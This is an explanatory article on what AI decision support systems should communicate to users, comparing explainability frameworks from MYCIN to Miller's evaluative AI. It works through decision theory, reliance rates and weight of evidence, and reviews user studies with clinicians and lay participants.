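# What an AI system should tell its users: recommendations, timing, consequences of alternatives, and how far to trust the answer

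## What does a person need to know in order to decide with an AI system's help?

An AI decision support system is software that gives information or advice to a person making a decision. A hospital program may estimate a patient's risk of infection, a bank's model may score a loan application, and an assistant built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) may answer a question about whether to change jobs. The person can accept the output, reject it, or weigh it alongside other considerations. Researchers have built and studied such systems since the 1970s, and much of their recent work is on explainable AI (XAI), which covers methods for showing people why a system produced its output.

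The user decides with the system's help, and the affected person is the one the decision is about. When a loan officer uses a system that scores applications, the officer is the user and the applicant is the affected person. Someone who consults an assistant about their own mortgage is both. Users and affected people can need different information. The officer has to know whether to rely on the score, while the applicant wants to know why a loan was refused and what could change that decision.

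*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026), a study of doctors and teachers, also separates the output, the decision and the outcome. In its example, a system recommends a 30 mg dose of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain eases (the outcome). A person can make a poor decision after receiving a sound output, and even a sound decision can lead to a bad outcome.

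### The parts of a decision

Decision theory breaks a choice into four parts: the options, the outcomes that could follow from each option, the probability of each outcome, and its value, meaning how good or bad it would be. A standard rule combines them by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability under a given option and adding up the results:

Expected value of option a = sum over outcomes o of [probability of o if the person does a × value of o]

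The option with the highest expected value is the one to choose.

Take Anna, an invented patient with invented numbers. Untreated, she has a 20% chance of a serious complication. Treatment lowers that chance to 12%, but in 5% of cases the treatment itself causes a harm that is just as serious. Her total risk is therefore 20% without treatment and 17% with it, so treatment is slightly better. (The sum assumes that no patient suffers both. If the two events were independent, 16.4% of treated patients would suffer at least one of them.)

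The 20% is a prediction of what is likely to happen if nobody intervenes, and many risk scores provide nothing more. From this number alone, a doctor can tell that Anna is in some danger but not whether treatment would help. The 12% and the 5% add that information because they describe the consequences of an alternative. Estimating them requires knowledge of cause and effect, which a model that only sorts patients by risk may not capture.

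The recommendation "Treat Anna" depends on all three numbers and on the value judgement that the complication and the harm from treatment are equally bad. If Anna thinks the treatment's harm is twice as bad, treatment scores 12 + 2 × 5 = 22, which is worse than the 20 for no treatment, so the advice reverses. This happens whenever she thinks the harm is more than 1.6 times as bad as the complication. Medical data can't settle that ratio because it depends on what Anna cares about, which is one reason to distinguish her from the doctor who uses the system.

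Anna's figures cover only one version of treatment and one of no treatment, so they don't help decide when to treat her. Treating today, treating next month and waiting for another test are separate options, each with its own probabilities. If the risk builds slowly, waiting a month might do no harm and allow time for a conclusive test.

The figures also don't show how reliable they are. A 20% risk that Anna will have a complication is different from a 20% chance that the system is mistaken. Treatment comes out ahead by only three percentage points, so if the true rate of harm from treatment were 8% rather than 5%, the two totals would be equal and there would be no case for treatment. A doctor would trust the recommendation less if she knew that the 5% came from a few dozen patients than if she knew that it came from a large trial.

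A user therefore needs to know four things from a system: what to do, when to do it, what would follow from the alternatives, and how far to trust the answer. These needs come from the structure of a choice rather than from any single author. Researchers have drawn up several lists of their own over the past fifty years, but these cover the four needs very unevenly.

### What designers expected users to ask

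MYCIN was a 1970s expert system, a program that applied if-then rules taken from specialists, and it advised doctors on infections. Its designers wanted doctors to accept it, but Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, cite an observation from 1970 that physicians saw formal decision aids as a threat to their jobs and standing. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter revised from a 1977 paper, argue that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

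MYCIN used two commands, WHY and HOW, to explain its reasoning during a consultation. In the chapter's sample consultation, the program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays a message that the fact will help determine the organism's category. It also lists three properties it has already established and shows the rule it is trying to apply, with a certainty factor of 0.8 for the conclusion. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of goals, from the organism's category to its identity, while HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor asks how the program established one of the three properties, it displays another rule; for a different property, it displays a message that the doctor had supplied the fact earlier.

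Scott and colleagues list nine basic types of explanation that such a program should be able to give, including how it made a certain decision, why it did not make another, and why it did or did not require a piece of information. All nine concern the program's own knowledge and reasoning. A doctor could trace a conclusion to its rules but could not learn why a rule was true. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a later chapter on MYCIN, cites a 1976 admission that the program lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in that sense. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, which covers 217 studies, Nunes and Jannach (2020) observe that early explanations were often logs of the rules applied, that non-experts found them hard to follow, and that many served only for debugging.

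Lim and Dey took a broader set of questions and watched people use them. Their earlier research had found that users ask more than "why" and "why not". In 2011 Lim and Dey, in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, described a phone application that inferred whether someone was free to take a call from their location, movement, surrounding sound, ringer setting, calendar and relationship to the caller. Users could pick from eight types of question:

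- what the current inference is
- why the application made it
- why not some other inference
- how to get a given result, that is, under which conditions it would appear
- what if the conditions were different
- which inputs the application used
- which outputs are possible
- how certain the inference is

Twelve people completed the study, in sessions of about two and a half hours. They walked around a university campus acting out situations, such as a phone ringing loudly in a library, and thought aloud as they used the application. Their questions depended on what they were trying to do. People who were checking on a friend mostly looked only at the inputs. Participants used explanations most when the application seemed to have made a mistake, and then several went straight to "why". Many also used "how to" and "inputs" to work out for themselves what a single "why not" would have given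 them.

Participants did not want much detail. The application gave up to nine reasons for an inference, and most participants attended to between one and three features. They liked certainty because it was a single number, but they interpreted it in very different ways. One called 73% good enough because it was above 50%. Another accepted a 93% inference that a friend was listening to music, and was confused when it turned out to be wrong. A third looked up the certainty of the alternatives, saw 8% for "talking", and became hesitant about calling. With twelve people and simulated sensor data, the study cannot show how common these habits are, but it does show that displaying a percentage does not determine how people will use it.

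"What if" in this list means asking how the model's output would change if its input changed, not what would happen if the user chose an alternative. A participant who changed the location to "library" learned which status the application would then display, but not whether her colleague would have called. A counterfactual explanation also describes the model, by stating how the input would have to differ for the output to change.

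The best-known list of what users need to know comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective contractors, describes a programme built around six user questions. Two are about the system's reasons ("Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?"). Three are about its reliability, namely when it succeeds, when it fails and when the user can trust it. The last is how to correct an error.

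All six questions concern either a decision the system has already made or its general record. None concerns what would happen if the user took another action. "Why not something else?" comes closest, but the system could answer it fully by giving only its grounds for ranking one option below another. The questions that begin with "when" are about the conditions under which the system works, not about timing. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update under the same title, placed the six questions beside a sample output, a picture labelled as a cat with probability 0.93. Nobody in that example has a decision to make, so the question of consequences does not arise.

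The programme's tests resembled real use more closely than its questions did. In one, an analyst would choose which flagged items from a large media collection to pursue. In the other, an operator would review an autonomous vehicle's simulated mission and decide which future tasks to delegate to it. Gunning planned to measure users' satisfaction, understanding and trust, and whether explanations improved their decisions.

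### Ten issues in any decision

A different tradition starts from the person who decides. According to *J. Frank Yates and a Decision-Making Theory for the Real World*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, a student asked the psychologist J. Frank Yates whether she should have an Indian or an American marriage, and he found that decision theory had almost nothing to offer her. He then collected accounts of decisions that the research literature could not explain, worked with air accident investigators, and arrived at ten issues that every decision settles, even if only by default. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) takes the list from a 2012 publication by Yates and Potworowski. The right-hand column below applies the list to Anna.

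| Issue | What the decider has to settle | Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether to make a decision at all | Is her risk high enough to consider treatment? |
| Mode | Who decides, and how | Anna, her doctor, or the two together |
| Investment | What resources to put into deciding | Whether to pay for another test first |
| Options | Which actions are available | Treat, or leave untreated |
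| Possibilities | What could happen under each action | The complication; the harm from treatment |
| Judgement | Which outcomes would happen | 20% untreated; 12% and 5% treated |
| Value | How much anyone with a stake would care | Both events equally bad |
| Trade-offs | How to weigh the outcomes and pick | 17% against 20% |
| Acceptability | How to get others to accept the choice | Her family, her insurer |
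| Implementation | How to carry the choice out | Arranging the treatment |

Miller derives five criteria for good decision support from the ten issues and adds a sixth. The first five are that a tool should help the user to identify and narrow down options, see the possible outcomes of each, judge which outcomes are likely, identify their good and bad effects on stakeholders, and make the trade-offs. The sixth is that the tool should help people understand how and why it works and when it fails. A tool can meet all six criteria without naming a best option, and Miller argues that it often should not name one.

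Asking for possibilities and judgement on every option amounts to asking for the consequences of alternatives. This is a large difference from the earlier lists, which were written with a machine in mind and leave those consequences out.

| List | What to do | When | Consequences of alternatives | How far to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's WHY and HOW | Reasoning behind a conclusion | Absent | Absent | Certainty factors on rules |
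| Lim and Dey | The inference and its reasons | Absent | Only the system's output under other inputs | Certainty |
| DARPA's six questions | Reasons for the system's choice | Absent | Only reasons against other choices | Success, failure, trust |
| Miller's six criteria | Options, value, trade-offs | Absent | Possibilities, judgement | Understanding how the tool works and fails |

The timing column is empty. Yates's own list comes closest to covering timing, since "need" raises the question of whether to decide now and "implementation" could include a date. Miller sets both aside, along with "mode" and "investment", as less relevant to AI research. Acceptability also has no criterion of its own, although an affected person's agreement would most naturally fall under it.

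### From information to action

These lists record what researchers thought people would ask, or what people chose from a menu. Mansi and colleagues instead asked what people would do with each piece of information. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient with an AI system's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock screen and described what they would want from it and how they would act.

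The researchers sorted the answers into 12 categories of information and 60 kinds of action. Most of the actions were mental, such as recognising an option, comparing the output with other knowledge, or setting an expectation. They counted 2,190 of these, compared with 270 actions in the outside world, such as calling a pharmacist, and 200 interactions with the system. An evaluation that records only clicks and changed decisions would miss most of what these participants said they did with an explanation.

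Participants most often wanted cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines or state teaching standards. They used these to check the system's information, find other options and decide whether to consult a colleague. Ways to get help or report an error led to the most actions in the outside world. Information about effects on patients, students and families came second. One doctor wanted drug costs beside the recommendations to judge whether a patient could afford to stay on the treatment.

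Reactions to accuracy figures were mixed. One teacher considered a good figure reason enough to use the system. Another supposed that 95% was good, but wondered what happened to the other 5% and whether those students would have any way to correct the mistake. Although she was in the role of a user, she was asking what a student affected by the system might ask.

Participants also wanted to know about alternatives. One of the study's categories covers how different input data would lead to different "decisions, outputs, or outcomes", which combines what the model would recommend with what would happen to the person. A student who learns that a different test score would change the recommendation still doesn't know whether they would do better in the harder course. Participants may well have wanted to know both. On timing, their demands concerned the speed of support (one doctor would allow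 20 minutes for a reply to a medical question) more than when to act on a recommendation.

The study's findings are limited to what fourteen people said they would do with a non-interactive screen. Nobody checked whether those actions would have led to better doses or placements. The findings are useful mainly to designers who want to state what they expect an explanation to achieve and then test it.

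### Trust and reliance

When asked what action would follow from seeing the model's variables, one doctor in those interviews said "I would trust the application more" and conceded that this was hardly an active verb. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something that could fail, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's answer. Either can occur without the other. A nurse may distrust a program but follow it because hospital policy requires it, and a doctor may trust a program but overrule it for a patient she knows well.

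Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Miller reports that researchers often attribute the first to automation bias, the assumption that a machine must be correct, and the second to algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that people would accept from a human. Each has its own rate:

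Over-reliance rate = cases where the system is wrong and the user follows it ÷ all cases where the system is wrong

Under-reliance rate = cases where the system is right and the user rejects it ÷ all cases where the system is right

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The user follows it on 72 of those 80 and on 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. Under-reliance is 8/80, or 10%, and over-reliance is 15/20, or 75%. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer yields the right one, so the user ends up with 72 + 5 = 77 correct answers. If she would have scored 70 alone, the system has helped her, but she still scores below the system's 80.

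Complementarity means that the person and the system together outperform either alone. In this example, the pair beats the system only if the user corrects more wrong answers than she overrides right ones. Because the system is right four times as often as it is wrong, one percentage point of under-reliance lowers the pair's accuracy as much as four points of over-reliance. If her under-reliance is 10%, her over-reliance must be below 60% for the pair to beat the system. This becomes harder as the system becomes more accurate, and a general warning to be sceptical can easily lower the pair's accuracy.

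Measuring the rates takes some care because a user who gives the same answer as the system may have reached it without relying on the system. Experimenters can separate agreement from reliance by asking for her own answer first and then looking at the cases where it differs from the system's.

Both formulas also work only if someone can tell when the system was wrong, which is easy when it labels a picture of a cat but hard when it advises on Anna's treatment. If her doctor follows the advice and treats her, she still has a 17% chance of serious harm, and that harm would not show that the advice was wrong. Whether the advice was right depends on whether treatment gives patients like her the lower risk and whether she considers the two harms equally bad.

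## Should the system say what to do, or set out the evidence and leave the choice?

A recommendation depends on values as well as predictions. When Anna counts the treatment's harm as twice as bad as the complication, the total for treatment rises from 17 to 22, while the total without it stays at 20. The advice changes from treating to not treating, although no prediction has changed. A screen that shows only "Treat" therefore depends on a judgment of how bad one harm is relative to the other, whether or not anyone made that judgment deliberately.

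Sometimes a developer or a hospital committee sets such values openly, but often they are implicit in a threshold. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and the doctor must either take a biopsy or leave the lesion alone. If missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, leaving the lesion has an expected cost of 9p and taking the biopsy has an expected cost of 1 − p. The biopsy is the better choice whenever p is above 10%. In general:

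Act when p > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

A program that names the more likely diagnosis changes its answer at a probability of 50%. That is the right threshold for deciding on a biopsy only if missing a melanoma is as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of melanoma is 30%, the program would display "not melanoma". That is a reasonable prediction, but a doctor who took it as advice to skip the biopsy would be making a serious mistake.

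The user and the affected person may also disagree about how serious each kind of error is. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, while the harm from a wrong refusal falls mostly on the applicant. If the bank sets its approval threshold to maximise profit, it counts the full loss from defaults but only the lost interest from wrong refusals.

Leaving the choice to the user doesn't solve this problem. If Anna's doctor gets the predictions without a recommendation, the doctor's view of the harm may replace the developer's, and Anna's view may still play no part. A system could instead ask Anna for her view, or it could advise treatment unless she considers the treatment's harm more than 1.6 times as bad as the complication. She can respond to that condition without knowing how the model works. With a dozen possible outcomes, however, the system would need eleven such ratios, and few people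 could give them with any confidence.

### The case for recommending

Recommendations save time because the user reads one answer instead of evidence on every option, which matters in a busy clinic or a bank with thousands of applications. Miller, the main critic of recommendations, accepts them when there are many decisions to make, when the stakes are low or when time is short. He also grants that a recommendation can work as a second opinion. If it matches the user's own judgement, it raises her confidence, rightly or wrongly, and if it differs, she may think again.

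Accuracy is a stronger argument for recommending an action. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a user to improve on it by overriding it, and a user who can't spot its errors well enough does best by always following it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who formed their own judgement first were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Giving experts more room to judge for themselves can therefore make final decisions worse.

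A balanced display of evidence can also mislead. If a model assigns one diagnosis a probability of 95%, a screen that gives equal space to the pros and cons of three diagnoses makes the question look more open than it is.

### Miller's case against recommending

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have both shown excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion, whether confident or not, and then the reasons for it. Prudence hardly ever gives an opinion, but asks what the person is proposing and offers evidence for and against that proposal and any alternative the person raises. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

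The survey is weak evidence. Bluster gives answers regardless of confidence, and a friend who gave an answer and honestly said how confident they were might have done better. People also don't necessarily prefer what helps them. Miller himself reports a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

His main argument is about fixation, the search for evidence to support one hypothesis without considering others. A recommendation supplies the hypothesis, and the usual explanation then adds reasons for it. Suppose a doctor suspects melanoma and the system recommends a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. If she asks why the answer was not melanoma, she'll receive the reasons against melanoma but none of the evidence for it.

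Miller also draws on Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people the evidence against the option they favour, but a weaker reason to withhold a recommendation, since starting with a definite idea seems to have helped the trainees who tested it. A system could recommend an option and list the strongest evidence against it, although a user may test a machine's idea less thoroughly than her own.

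Miller's other objection is that users lose control. A system that makes a recommendation also determines which option gets attention, and the user can do little except accept or reject it. He adds that a recommendation changes what the user is trying to explain. Without one, a doctor considers which diseases might explain a patient's symptoms, but once she has a machine's diagnosis, she considers how the machine might have reached it.

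*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) uses a mathematical model to show how recommendations could lead to worse decisions. The decision-maker in the model adheres too closely to recommendations, so withholding the risk prediction can improve outcomes even though she loses information. The same problem can arise when she sees only a risk percentage, because it can imply a recommendation. The model shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

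Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option and does not necessarily recommend one. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows her that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine the other diagnoses the same way before deciding.

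Miller rates five kinds of support against his six criteria. A rating of "partly" generally means that the user gets help with the recommended option only. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. With delayed advice, the system holds back its recommendation so that the user thinks first.

| Kind of support | Options | Possibilities | Judgement | Value | Trade-offs | Understanding the tool |
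|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Recommendation with explanation | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Recommendation from an interpretable model | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Delayed advice | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are Miller's own judgments, not measurements. He acknowledges that none of the five designs helps with values. Evaluative AI could show Anna's doctor the 12% and the 5%, but it would not help anyone find out how much Anna minds either outcome.

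Miller concedes other limits. Evaluative AI suits infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It takes more mental effort, and he expects experiments to show people avoiding that effort and making worse decisions as a result. People who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence. Miller saw something like this in expert board-game players, many of whom did not really engage with an AI assistant's recommendations or explanations.

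The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is more encouraging on that point. Of its 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim they assessed, and only three never opened any. Participants still followed the AI's prediction in about 36% of the cases where it was wrong.

### Weight of evidence

To build an evaluative tool, designers need a way to calculate how strongly each fact supports or undermines an option. Le and colleagues use weight of evidence, a measure from probability theory. For a hypothesis h and an observed fact x:

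woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

P(x | h) is the probability of observing x if h is true, and P(x | not h) is its probability if h is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference. The weight is also the amount by which the fact changes the log odds of h, where the odds are the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false:

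Log odds after the evidence = log odds before + sum of the weights

Suppose 20% of patients like the one in the doctor's office have a certain disease, so the odds that he has it are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. He has a rash, which occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it, and a fever, which occurs in 30% of those with it and 60% of those without.

| Evidence | Likelihoods | Ratio | Weight (natural log) | Odds afterwards |
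|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.25 |
| Rash | 0.6 and 0.2 | 3 | +1.10 | 0.75 |
| Fever | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.375 |

Odds of 0.375 correspond to a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. The two weights add up to +0.41, so on balance the evidence supports the disease, but the patient probably does not have it. A display with a long bar for the rash and a shorter one for the fever could easily make the doctor think the patient probably does, so she also needs to see the 20% probability she started from.

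Adding the weights assumes that each sign provides separate information. Suppose itching occurs in exactly the patients who have the rash. Once the doctor has seen the rash, the itching adds no information, but a program that counts both would multiply the odds by 3 twice. Without the fever, it would report a probability of 69% when the correct figure is 43%. Le and colleagues' model treats features as independent, although the method also works with other models.

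The tool can show weights as numbers or seven grades, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour". Le and colleagues also propose multiplying each weight by the importance the user gives that piece of evidence. A doctor who notices that dense hair in a photograph has a large weight in a cancer diagnosis could set the hair's importance to zero.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to images of skin lesions. The user uploads an image, selects one of seven diagnoses, and sees which visual features support it and which count against it. The features have names such as "regular pigmentation" in one version and only numbers in the other, where the user has to work out their meaning from example images. On 140 test images, the evidence-based models performed about as well as the ordinary image-recognition networks they were built on. The researchers tested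 the models' accuracy but not whether the tool helped doctors.

Weight of evidence helps a user judge what is true, which is only part of deciding what to do. Whether a 27% chance of disease justifies treatment still depends on how bad it would be to treat a healthy patient compared with leaving a sick one untreated.

### An experiment with house prices

Le and colleagues tested their approach on 302 lay people recruited online. Each participant saw 12 houses with six features, such as age, location and quality of construction, and rated how likely each house was to have a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, and participants did not know this.

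One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

| Measure | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
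| Time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures both accuracy and confidence. It is the average, across all the houses, of the squared gap between the likelihood a participant gave her answer and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Participants given evidence on every option scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer. But all three groups scored poorly. Their averages were all worse than 0.25, the score a participant would get by giving each of her answers a likelihood of 50%, whether or not the answers were right.

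The reliance figures also need care, because only one group saw the model's prediction. For the others, the researchers measured agreement with a prediction that participants hadn't seen, not reliance on it. Even so, evidence on every option largely reveals the prediction, since the model chooses the price with the most evidence in its favour.

Another 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. People who saw evidence on every option referred to the evidence more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. People who saw the evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it and relied on the features of the house, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was about.

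Showing people the evidence did not prevent mistakes when the model behind it was wrong. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

A model that is wrong half the time gives an unusual advantage to any design that makes people agree with it less. The published rates make it possible to estimate what would happen with a better model. Compared with evidence on every option, the recommendation adds 24.4 − 17.8 = 6.6 percentage points of correct choices when the model is right, and loses 73.9 − 53.3 = 20.6 points when it is wrong. If q is the share of cases in which the model is right, the recommendation comes out ahead when:

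6.6 × q > 20.6 × (1 − q)

This is true when q is above 20.6 ÷ 27.2, or about 76%. The table shows the percentage of correct choices at three levels of accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | People with a recommendation | People with evidence on every option | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 61% | 50% |
| 76% | 69% | 69% | 76% |
| 90% | 77% | 73% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one. With three prices, a person who rejects "medium" still has to choose between "low" and "high". If only half of these people choose correctly, the recommendation's loss shrinks to 10.3 points, and the recommendation does better when the model is right more than about 61% of the time.

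It also assumes that the rates of reliance stay the same at every level of accuracy. People who watched a system succeed nine times out of ten would probably follow it more often, including when it was wrong. If the rates did hold, people working with a 90% accurate model would do much worse than the model alone under either design, which is the strongest form of the argument for simply following an accurate system.

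### A lower threshold for saying yes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tried a different task and a more accurate system. Their 290 participants, all based in the UK, looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The puzzles contained misleading clues. The researchers simulated the AI with answers that they had generated in advance with GPT-4, a language model, and set its accuracy at 70%. Participants worked with one of five designs:

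- no AI
- a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty
- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations
- the exploration of evidence and uncertainty, without a recommendation

Participants completed ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it. Overall accuracy, measured with Brier scores, did not differ significantly between the groups, but decision time did. Participants took 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. Over 10,000 decisions, that difference would add up to about 54 hours.

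The lack of a difference in accuracy fits the house-price arithmetic fairly well. At 70% accuracy, those rates would put the two designs within two percentage points of each other. This may be a coincidence, because the tasks and interfaces were so different.

Benk and Miller were mainly interested in the kinds of error people made. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. The hit rate H is the share of puzzles with a theme in which the participant finds it. The false alarm rate F is the share of puzzles without the theme in which she reports it anyway. The two measures are:

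Sensitivity: d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. Someone with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0. Someone with 50% hits and 4.6% false alarms has the same d' but a c of 0.84. Both tell the puzzles apart equally well, but the second is more cautious, so she misses more real themes and reports fewer false ones.

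In the experiment, the threshold c was 1.16 without AI, which is very cautious. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21, and one with an explanation by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the designs. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias" because a test of accuracy alone would miss it.

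Whether it is a bias depends on where the threshold ought to be. In the standard version of the theory, the best criterion is:

Best c = (1 ÷ d') × ln [(share without a theme × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share with a theme × cost of a miss)]

If half the puzzles contain a theme and both errors are equally bad, the best threshold c is 0. Every group was well above that, so recommendations would have moved people closer to the best threshold. But if d' is 1.5 and a false alarm is about 5.7 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is 1.16, and lowering it from there is a mistake. Benk and Miller motivate their study with a forensic analyst who identifies suspects, and many people would accept that accusing an innocent person is about that much worse than missing a guilty one.

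The researchers don't report how many puzzles contained a theme, so we can't tell from their results which description is right. In interpreting the results, they treat the threshold people use without AI as the correct one. That is a judgement about how serious each kind of error is relative to the other, much like the one Anna has to make about her treatment.

Knowledge of the task improved participants' sensitivity but made no difference to their thresholds. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were lay people who knew more about this kind of puzzle, so the finding may not apply to forensic analysts or doctors.

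Miller co-wrote both experiments, so neither is an independent test of his proposal. The later one counts against it, however, since people who explored the evidence without a recommendation were slower and no more accurate than those who received one.

### What clinicians did and wanted

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a project in a Norwegian hospital. The project's developers had built a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it with nine infants. To limit the system's effect on treatment, the hospital required them to decide on each infant's further care before seeing the risk score.

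The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, and got few useful answers. They then showed the clinicians the score with no explanation. The first infant's score was 1%, which matched the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. The second infant's score was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about this child, and one asked to see the data the model had used.

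Around this time, the developers watched the three clinicians, who disagreed about another infant, replay a ten-second clip until they agreed. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the predicted risk for each five seconds of video. When the graph rose near the end of the third infant's video, the clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own.

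The clinicians seriously disagreed with the system's estimate for the eighth infant, which put the risk at 76%. They thought the risk was low. One of them asked what she had missed, watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the infant more closely.

This system gave the clinicians an answer and helped them examine it. The graph showed them where to look, but not what the model had detected there. The disagreement over the eighth infant prompted a check they might not have made if the system had only offered evidence on request.

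Sporsem and colleagues point out that rewatching videos takes time. They also warn that clinicians may read their own reasoning into the graph and believe that the model thinks as they do. If its output then differs from their assessment, they may assume they missed something. The study did not measure whether the clinicians' assessments became more accurate. The hospital, the university and one of the study's authors could profit from sales of the system.

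Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed seven nurses and resident doctors at an intensive care unit in Bristol. One doctor said, "I'm really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system", and wanted to see the data and make the decision. Another would trust a list of factors supporting a patient's discharge more than a repeated statement that the patient was ready to leave. A nurse thought staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this".

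The doctor who disliked recommendations also worried that a doctor shown three options might not consider a fourth. Evaluative tools that filter out unlikely diagnoses carry the same risk. Even a shortlist guaranteed to include the right diagnosis for a set percentage of patients would omit it for some.

These clinicians also had little time to read evidence. They wanted a basic summary inside the software they already used, with more detail a click away. Some of the evidence they relied on was not in any computer, such as how a patient looked and behaved when seen from the end of the bed, and whether a suitable ward had a free bed. A tool that weighs only recorded data would leave this out, so its balance of evidence for and against a discharge could be wrong even if every weight were correct. The study had seven participants and no senior consultants, so we cannot tell from it how widespread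 these views are. None of the participants used a working system.

### Arguments for and against

In the weight-of-evidence approach, each fact counts directly for or against a hypothesis. Clinical reasoning often has more steps, as when a symptom supports a diagnosis and the diagnosis supports a treatment. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such chains with formal argumentation, a branch of AI that models how arguments support and attack one another.

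Each symptom, diagnosis and treatment becomes an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1. Weighted links show which arguments support or attack others. The system calculates each argument's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of the arguments that support or attack it, and ranks the options by strength. In a simplified medical example, every argument starts at 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both finish at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) at 0.31.

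Yin and colleagues set out principles that a good ranking should satisfy. For instance, adding evidence for an option should never lower its rank, and two options with the same evidence should rank equally. They report that several existing methods satisfy these two principles, but they do not know whether small changes in the evidence could produce large changes in those methods' rankings.

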